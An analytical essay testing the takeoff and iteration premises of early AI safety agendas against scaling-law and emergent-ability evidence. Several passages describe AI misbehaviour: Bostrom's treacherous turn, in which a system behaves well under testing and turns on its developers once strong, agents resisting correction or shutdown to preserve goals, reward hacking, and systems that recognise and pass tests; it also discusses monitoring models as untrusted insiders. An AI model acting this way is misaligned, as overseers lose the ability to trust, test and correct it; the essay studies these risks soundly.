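# Smooth Scaling, Emergent Abilities and the Takeoff Premises of the 2014–2016 AI Safety Agendas

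## What the 2014–2016 agendas assumed and what would test it

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Several of the field's founding texts date from 2014 to 2016. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a technical agenda. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. These texts predate the large language models that now dominate AI.

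These writers made different assumptions about whether AI developers can rely on trial and error, as most engineers do. The no-iteration premise is that alignment must be right for the first critically powerful system, because nobody could correct a failure in that system. The iteration premise is that developers can find and fix safety problems in successive systems as capability grows.

The two technical agendas contain almost nothing about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Most of their arguments do not depend on that speed, so the disagreement is not only about whether takeoff would leave time for repairs.

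### One chance

Bostrom states the no-iteration premise most plainly in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that it looks like "we will only get one chance" to solve the problem of controlling what a superintelligence would do. His reason is that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. He repeated the point in an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website. Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, also takes his argument to be that developers get one chance because a running AI will resist changes to its final goals.

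Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days, and he took an intelligence explosion seriously. A faster takeoff makes his problem worse because people have less time to notice that something is wrong. But the sentence in the preface does not depend on a fast takeoff. A system that took thirty years to become superintelligent and then refused correction would also leave people with one chance.

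MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The later edition, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), posed three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent cooperates with its programmers as they improve its design. Soares and Fallenstein justified the third by saying that "mistakes in early AI systems are inevitable". They wanted correction to be possible but doubted that it would be by default.

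Soares and Fallenstein argue that tests can mislead. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein infer that a capable search process will find strategies its designers didn't consider, and that good behaviour in a test setting is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. In their view, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working are not enough without a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

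Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess to illustrate the kind of theoretical understanding they want. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution using game trees and backtracking. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the concept a programmer could hardly justify trusting a practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory, but they argue that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can cost lives.

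Their other reason is that a smarter-than-human system may be hard to correct. Programmers fix an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and editing its code. A superintelligent one could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create further agents. By default, it would also have an incentive to preserve its current goals, since an agent with different goals would not pursue them. Soares and Fallenstein expected simple penalties for deception to fail because the agent would avoid whatever met the technical definition of deception and keep resisting in other ways. They wanted corrigible agents, which reason as if they are incomplete and possibly flawed and therefore accept correction. A toy version of this is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing. They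 knew of no satisfactory solution.

Soares and Fallenstein said almost nothing about takeoff. They wanted their research to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrive "in ten years or in one hundred years", and they mentioned the intelligence explosion by name in a footnote. They also allowed that not every problem needs solving in advance, because early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the design work if people had grounds to trust it. They made an exception for error tolerance, because nobody can safely delegate a problem to an agent that has incentives to deceive them. The first edition of their agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, gave this point its own section, "Research that Cannot be Delegated".

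Bostrom states the no-iteration premise, but it is partly implicit in the MIRI agenda. Soares and Fallenstein state that tests are insufficient, that theory must come first, and that powerful agents would by default resist correction. They do not state that there will be a single decisive first system, which follows only if one also assumes that their work on corrigibility fails or that developers ignore it.

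MIRI's researchers extended the same worry to machine learning two years later. Taylor and colleagues (2016) required that solutions apply to systems much more capable than any that then existed. They called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. This requirement, too, applies regardless of how quickly capabilities grow.

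### Problems ready for experiment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from the other end. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and they chose problems "ready for experimentation today". They illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that route is quicker.
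- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for a mess-free office by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it must learn which stray objects to throw away, though it can only rarely ask.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues knew Bostrom's scenarios but chose not to argue from them. They thought that discussing misspecified goals in superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and that it was better to frame the discussion around practical issues with current techniques. They did not forecast takeoff speed, and their choice of problems did not depend on such a forecast.

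"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not state the iteration premise either. It says that the fundamental challenges it describes should become more important as AI systems advance and take on larger roles. A reader can infer that fixes worked out on today's systems will help with tomorrow's, and that there will be time to adapt them. But the paper does not claim that mistakes will be reversible. It defines safe exploration partly as avoiding irrecoverable consequences, and it warns that autonomous systems in control of industrial processes, for example, can do harm that humans cannot necessarily correct.

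Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, gave a further reason in 2016 for working with existing methods. He considered the possibility that developers would build "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability across the board) by extending known techniques, without new insight into how intelligence works, and he put the chance of this above 10%. In that case, researchers could study most of the alignment problem immediately, because existing proposals depended little on details that only later systems would reveal. People often group him with the optimists about iteration, which is accurate on this point, but he also thought that building such systems would not necessarily make alignment more approachable and that surprisingly rapid progress would increase the danger. His argument supports early work on existing methods much more than it supports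 the hope that trial and correction will solve the remaining problems.

Explicit statements of the iteration premise come from outside the agendas. A commenter in the online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced capability existed. He thought the two "must co-evolve", and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable to his own thinking about safety. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) made the case at length in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He compared the control problem to the range of electric-car batteries, because in both cases nobody has the solution yet, but people know roughly where it will come from, namely further work of the same kind. He argued that agency, the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees and will reach machines incrementally.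 IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it named. Agar thought that the gradual arrival of agency would give humans ample protection.

Agar makes the most direct argument from gradual progress to safety in this early literature, but his battery analogy has a gap. An AI system, unlike a battery, might behave differently because it is being tested.

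### Three questions

The two premises differ on step size, carry-over and recoverability, and evidence about one of these may be irrelevant to the others. Step size is how much more capable each system is than the one before it. Carry-over is whether lessons from failures and fixes in weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Recoverability is whether people can notice a failure and undo it before it does permanent harm.

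| Question | Expectation under the no-iteration premise | Expectation under the iteration premise |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Perhaps large, though the main arguments do not need it | Small enough that each system resembles the one before |
| Carry-over | Fixes fail once a system is able to see through them or work around them | Failures show up early in milder forms, and the fixes need only adaptation |
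| Recoverability | At some level of capability the system prevents or evades correction | Developers or users catch failures while they can still shut down, retrain or withdraw the system |

The entries for the no-iteration side come fairly directly from Bostrom, from Soares and Fallenstein, and from Taylor and colleagues. The entries for the iteration side are mostly reconstructions, because Amodei and colleagues did not set out to defend such a premise.

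A few machine learning terms recur in the evidence gathered since 2020. A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps so that the network does better on example data or at earning a reward. Compute is the amount of calculation that a training run uses. Model scale normally means the number of parameters, although writers often use "scale" loosely for parameters, data and compute together. Loss measures a language model's error in predicting text, so a lower loss is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

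### Jumps relative to inputs and jumps in time

"Sudden" progress can mean two things that have little to do with each other. Write capability as a function of the inputs to AI development, C = f(x), where x stands for compute, data and research effort, and let x grow over time. The speed of progress in calendar time is then

dC/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt.

Capability jumps relative to inputs if f is shaped so that a little more compute or research produces much more capability. Even if f is smooth, capability can jump in calendar time if the inputs start to grow very fast.

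*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If each tenfold increase added ten points on some broad benchmark, developers would see a ten-point gain every 20 months. If inputs began to grow tenfold every week, developers would see that gain every week, even though the curve relating inputs to scores had not changed. They could in principle still stop at each tenfold increase and test what they had built, but they would have days to study each system instead of a year and a half.

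Step size depends on the curve and on how much compute increases from one system to the next. A developer who increases compute a thousandfold between two systems takes a large step even if the curve is smooth. A smooth curve lets developers take smaller steps by training many systems in between, but whether they do depends on money and policy.

### Approximate continuity

The clearest modern statement of the iteration premise comes from Shah and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, who list five assumptions behind their safety plan. One is approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capability will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large discontinuous jumps relative to those inputs. They explicitly do not assume continuity over calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will come to automate research and speed up the development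 of their successors, which could look like a large jump on the calendar. They count this as consistent with continuity because research effort is one of the inputs.

They think that if a single step could lead from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. If progress is approximately continuous, they can test their methods on each generation and discover flawed assumptions that appear only as capability improves. They then need methods only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and can leave anything more powerful for later. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, wanted conceptual foundations that would hold for almost any sufficiently advanced system.

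Shah and colleagues do not require perfect predictability. They can tolerate sudden improvements on three conditions:

- Not too large. A system should not go in a single jump from being wholly incapable of a task to doing it reliably. Moderate jumps carry some risk, but the harms that most concern them require a system to execute complex plans, and that takes reliable performance.
- Not too frequent. Surprises should be rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable expense. A laboratory can mount an emergency effort now and then, and cannot run on emergency efforts.
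- Not too general. A sudden gain should stay within a narrow capability. Whatever the system still does badly will then limit what it can accomplish in the real world.

These conditions make the premise testable, which the 2016 literature did not do. They come closest to giving a threshold in their supporting argument, where they claim that performance on a task almost never jumps from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. The evidence includes disputed cases of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. They judge the support for continuity "relatively robust" but advise caution because no theory rules out discontinuities.

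They also warn that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model, such as prompting it differently or connecting it to other software, and that these often take little compute. Even with a smooth training curve, if someone outside the laboratory found a powerful method of this sort, users everywhere would suddenly have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

### Why smooth capability is not enough

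Approximate continuity is an assumption about the size of steps in capability. Even if it is true, the iteration premise also requires that lessons from earlier systems carry over to later ones and that failures be recoverable. Bostrom described in 2014 how both conditions could fail when progress is smooth.

Bostrom's story, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with decades of gradual improvement. Driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. People conclude, on good data, that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a more general system in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and it behaves better as it becomes smarter. They release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A system with bad goals does best by cooperating while it is weak,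 but no longer needs to once it is strong. He also described a version in which the system doesn't plot early on. Its goal is to please its sponsor, and it behaves well until it is clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more reliably.

The scenario does not require a jump in capability. The system's behaviour changes abruptly once it is capable enough to benefit from misbehaving. Before then, a safe system and one waiting to misbehave would both behave well, so even a long record of good behaviour would not show which one people had.

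A little probability theory shows how much this matters. Let p be the prior probability that a system is safe, u the probability that it is unsafe in a way that ordinary tests can reveal, and m the probability that it is unsafe but recognises tests and passes them all. If a system of the revealable kind passes any one test with probability q, independently of the others, then after n passes the probability that the system is safe is

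p / (p + m + u·qⁿ).

As n grows, the last term vanishes and the result approaches p/(p + m). With p = 0.6, u = 0.3 and m = 0.1, confidence never rises above about 86%, however many tests the system passes, because tests of the same kind all miss the same failures. To exceed that limit, researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to inspect the system's internal workings or the theory Soares and Fallenstein were asking for, which would explain why the system behaves as it does.

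The argument is strong only if m is substantial, and the story does not establish that. Systems might attempt deception clumsily long before they can do it well, in which case small steps would give people a warning and a chance to study the problem while it was still harmless. Whether this happens is a question about carry-over, and observation can provide evidence about it.

Shah and colleagues' plan relies on more than continuity. Besides trying to train an aligned model, they propose a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and restricted access, so that it cannot do severe harm even if it is misaligned. This defence is meant to secure recoverability directly. If a large step in capability takes developers well past what they intended, they can still try again as long as they can see what the system is doing and shut it down.

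## How predictably loss falls in scaling experiments

As language models and their training sets grow, loss falls along smooth curves that researchers have measured very carefully. These curves are the most precise evidence that AI progress is approximately continuous, although they measure prediction error, not capability itself.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over all positions in a test text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the right token.

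A scaling experiment begins with a family of small models that differ in size, data or compute but share a recipe, meaning the same architecture, kind of data and training method. Researchers plot the final losses against compute (or another input) on logarithmic axes. If loss follows a power law, L = kC^(−f), then

ln L = ln k − f ln C,

and the points lie on a straight line with slope −f. The researchers extend the line to the budget of a much larger model, note the loss it gives there, train the large model and compare. The comparison matters most, because a line can fit the small models closely and still miss the large one.

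### The first scaling laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues varied the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size, using roughly 50 years of processor time in total. Error fell as a power law in all four fields. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between about 0.07 and 0.35, so error fell much more slowly as data grew. Better architectures reduced error without increasing the exponent. For word-level language models, two quite different architectures had almost the same exponent, 0.066.

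The power law also held only above a minimum dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did no better than guessing, so anyone extrapolating from those results would have predicted no improvement from more data.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that knowing error follows a power law in data does not let a developer predict the error of a particular model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues filled much of this gap for language in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems", advised the project. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as N^(−0.076) when the number of parameters N was the bottleneck, as D^(−0.095) when the number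 of training tokens D was, and as C^(−0.050) when they divided compute C well between parameters and tokens. The compute law covered about eight orders of magnitude. The one clear departure from it came where networks went from one layer to two, and Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the fit.

With an exponent of 0.05, increasing compute tenfold multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Doubling compute lowers loss by about 3%. A large drop in one step therefore requires an enormous increase in compute. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

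### The floor under the loss

Kaplan and colleagues recognised that a pure power law cannot hold forever, because it heads towards zero loss and no model can predict natural text with certainty. They also found that their laws contradicted each other at larger scales, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws cross at about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7, and conjectured that this loss might be close to the true unpredictability of text.

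Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constants A and a set how large it is and how quickly it shrinks.
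- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training, with B and b playing the same roles.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their E is very close to Kaplan and colleagues' 1.7, but this may be partly luck, since the two groups used different text and loss depends on how one divides text into tokens.

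Training compute C is roughly 6ND. For a fixed budget, loss is lowest where a·A/Nᵃ = b·B/Dᵇ, so if N and D are chosen optimally, A/Nᵃ and B/Dᵇ shrink in proportion as the budget grows. The part of the loss above E therefore falls as C to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.154. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and reports that nearly all studies find about 0.05 when they leave E out.

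Both descriptions can fit the same small models. The table starts from a loss of 2.70, chosen for illustration, and extrapolates each of them.

| Compute | No floor, exponent 0.05 | Floor of 1.69, exponent 0.154 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10× | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| 100× | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| 1,000× | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| 10,000× | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| 100,000× | 1.52 | 1.86 |

The two columns are nearly identical over the first tenfold increase, but by the last row the first column is below the floor. In the second column, the last tenfold increase lowers total loss by less than 4% but removes 30% of the loss above the floor, which is the only part that can be removed. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could mean a significant gain in quality.

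Estimating E is difficult. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. They first had to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They could not estimate a law reliably after trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. The smooth curve describes the best run at each size, so an experimenter who tunes carelessly may not see it.

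The well-tuned scaling laws extrapolated successfully over about an order of magnitude. Further out, the predictions depended mostly on E, the floor that loss approaches with scale, and independent samples of runs gave very different values for it. This affected a comparison of two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The design that did worse in the tests appeared to overtake the other at larger scales if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

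### What Hoffmann and colleagues corrected

Kaplan and colleagues' law also gave the wrong allocation of compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

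Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate, which developers lower during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed-length schedule for all their models. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would have had on a schedule that ended there, so short training runs looked less effective than they were. Many of the Kaplan models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve bends slightly, so fits to small models give different predictions from fits to larger ones. Lourie and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to other details, including how each group counted parameters.

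Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better on every part of a large collection of test texts and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. The correction had therefore made a successful prediction about a large model, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

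Their formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. If compute were already divided optimally, getting the same improvement by adding more would take almost four times as much, or about a year of growth in the largest training runs at the rate Shah and colleagues cite. Developers could get that improvement at once by correcting how they divided the same compute between model size and training data.

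A law can therefore fit smoothly over many orders of magnitude and still mislead developers about how to train. In this case the mistake was expensive but harmless, and other researchers found it within about two years by running more experiments, which is how errors should be found if the iteration premise is right.

### The GPT-4 prediction

The best-known test of extrapolation on a frontier model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Very large runs are too expensive to repeat for tuning, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial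 results, and the final loss was very close to it.

Ten thousandfold is a much longer extrapolation than Lourie and colleagues would trust from their own small models. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that OpenAI's fit and test together spanned about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A range that wide probably allowed a much better estimate of the loss floor than four neighbouring model sizes could.

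The result is strong evidence that a well-controlled training recipe can follow its predicted loss curve at the frontier. But it comes from a single run, which outsiders cannot repeat because OpenAI withheld the model's size, compute and training data. Companies also have less reason to publish failed predictions. OpenAI claimed this accuracy only for loss and part of one coding test, and warned that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

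### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The curves so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, such as reaching a correct answer in mathematics. Researchers usually plot the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot rise above 100%, so its curve has to flatten.

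Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted more stably than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵏ)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and k sets how steep the middle of the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, R_max is 60% and k is 1, going from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid raises the pass rate from about 24% to 40%. The next tenfold increase raises it to about 56%, and the one after that adds about 3 points. Gains per tenfold increase in compute therefore vary much more than they do for pretraining loss, and a larger k makes them vary even more.

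*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours and could extrapolate from early, low-compute runs to much larger ones. Their fits leave out about the first 1,500 processor-hours of training. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not show how well the skill transfers to anything else.

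Estimating the ceiling raises the same difficulty as estimating E. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most reinforcement learning runs never reach, so several groups fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead. A curve that levels off and a line that rises without limit both fitted the observed data almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning, where training was noisier. The GPT-4 prediction covered a far larger increase in compute, a factor of ten thousand.

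*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its fitted laws at ten to a hundred times the compute used to fit them. It concludes that scaling laws probably do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. One reason to doubt them is that the model's own behaviour generates the training data, so the data change as the model does, whereas a text corpus stays the same throughout pretraining.

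Developers can also use more compute after training by letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. There is little evidence on how regularly this improves performance. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate extrapolation of the error rate on competition mathematics problems as the chain of reasoning gets longer. It used data from an experiment that other researchers had already published, so this is a weaker test than OpenAI's, which predicted a result that did not yet exist.

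Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can therefore produce curves as smooth as those for pretraining loss, but nobody in this work has shown that these curves extrapolate nearly as far. This weakens the case for predictability, because pass rates are closer to the capabilities that safety researchers worry about than loss is.

### From loss to step size

The pretraining evidence supports the view that, for a fixed recipe, average prediction error falls in small steps as scale increases. Nobody has a settled explanation for this, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason loss follows a power law as unclear. Developers who expect the curve to continue are relying on its record, not on the kind of theory Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

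Even a perfect prediction of loss is not enough to predict which abilities a model will have. Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 3% in loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Yet Chinchilla scored 14 percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and did worse on 4 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The text it produced without a prompt was about as toxic as Gopher's. Truthfulness and toxicity both bear on safety, and nobody could have predicted from the loss that truthfulness would improve sharply while toxicity stayed about the same.

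Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability, just as economic growth doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. Loss is an average over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if individual skills arrive suddenly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that scores on single tasks may improve, level off or get worse as models grow, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once loss drops below a threshold. Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities at equal loss, but that this no longer holds when the data change.

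Developers often change their data and the rest of the training recipe, and a law fitted to the old recipe cannot predict the effect. Hestness and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since new architectures shifted the curve without making it steeper. But the changes that matter most today may come in post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that post-training often brings out latent abilities and leaves models with similar compute performing very differently.

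The scaling laws also do not determine how quickly developers will increase compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a single thousandfold increase would remove about two thirds of the reducible loss. Predictability makes such a jump less financially risky, because a company that can forecast a run's loss from models ten thousand times smaller has less need to train models of intermediate size. The iteration premise depends on those intermediate models, because developers can look for safety failures only in systems they have built.

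## Abrupt gains on benchmarks and the dispute over metrics

On some benchmarks, small and medium-sized language models do no better than chance but a larger model does well. Researchers reported many such jumps between 2020 and 2022, even though the models' loss was falling smoothly. In 2023 critics argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They had a good case about the plots, but changing the scoring rule doesn't change how soon a model becomes useful or dangerous, which is what matters for step size.

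The dispute is easier to follow if one separates three claims that people often run together:

- Discontinuity: something about the models changes abruptly as they get larger.
- Fast arrival: a model does a task well although the next smaller model in its family could hardly do it.
- Unforeseeability: nobody could have predicted the improvement from the smaller models.

None of these follows from the others. A smooth curve can rise from 8% to 80% between two models, and an abrupt change can be predictable, as with the start of a solar eclipse, which astronomers predict to the second.

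### What researchers reported

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI tested the models with few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples, and gave them no further training. The largest model answered 100% of two-digit additions correctly, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 25.5% of four-digit ones. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that no GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters reached 1% on three-digit addition. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%.

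Two more examples come from Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had also co-written "Concrete Problems". DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had made very little difference.

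Ganguli and colleagues saw no conflict between these jumps and smooth scaling laws, because performance on a single task can vary much more than an average, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. They worried that predictable loss would encourage companies to build large models whose abilities nobody knew in advance. Their examples were harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

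BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors, let researchers look for abrupt gains systematically. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who created it, proposed two indicators, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as linearity and breakthroughness. A task scores high on linearity if performance improves steadily with scale, and high on breakthroughness if most of the improvement comes at one point.

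Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected results of this kind and gave the phenomenon its usual definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against scale, the line stays flat near chance and then rises well above it, so anyone extending the flat part would predict no improvement. They plotted eight tasks across five model families, measuring scale as training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Three of the plots illustrate the range:

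- Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, from BIG-bench. GPT-3 stays near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, stays near zero until 10²³ FLOPs, or 68 billion parameters.
- TruthfulQA, the test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gopher models do no better than chance until the largest, trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, which scores more than 20 points above it.
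- Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models fail at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Google's PaLM does better than chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues did not regard these thresholds as fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not. The researchers suggested that better training data or differences in architecture might explain PaLM's advantage. If so, a developer can cross a threshold without building a larger model.

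### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues had noticed that exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, could hide gradual improvement. For six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this observation into a general explanation of emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

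They start from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^(−a), where c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is then

q = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)),

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the answer has K tokens and the scoring rule requires all of them. If errors are independent, the expected score is q^K. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. If researchers instead count wrong tokens, they get about K(1 − q), which falls in proportion to the error rate.

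For a ten-token answer, the two scoring rules give the following results.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, adds 49 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that models learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task suddenly.

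In this model, a longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper, because multiplying the loss by K has the same effect as changing the constant c. Models that can already add two-digit numbers may therefore appear completely unable to add four-digit ones.

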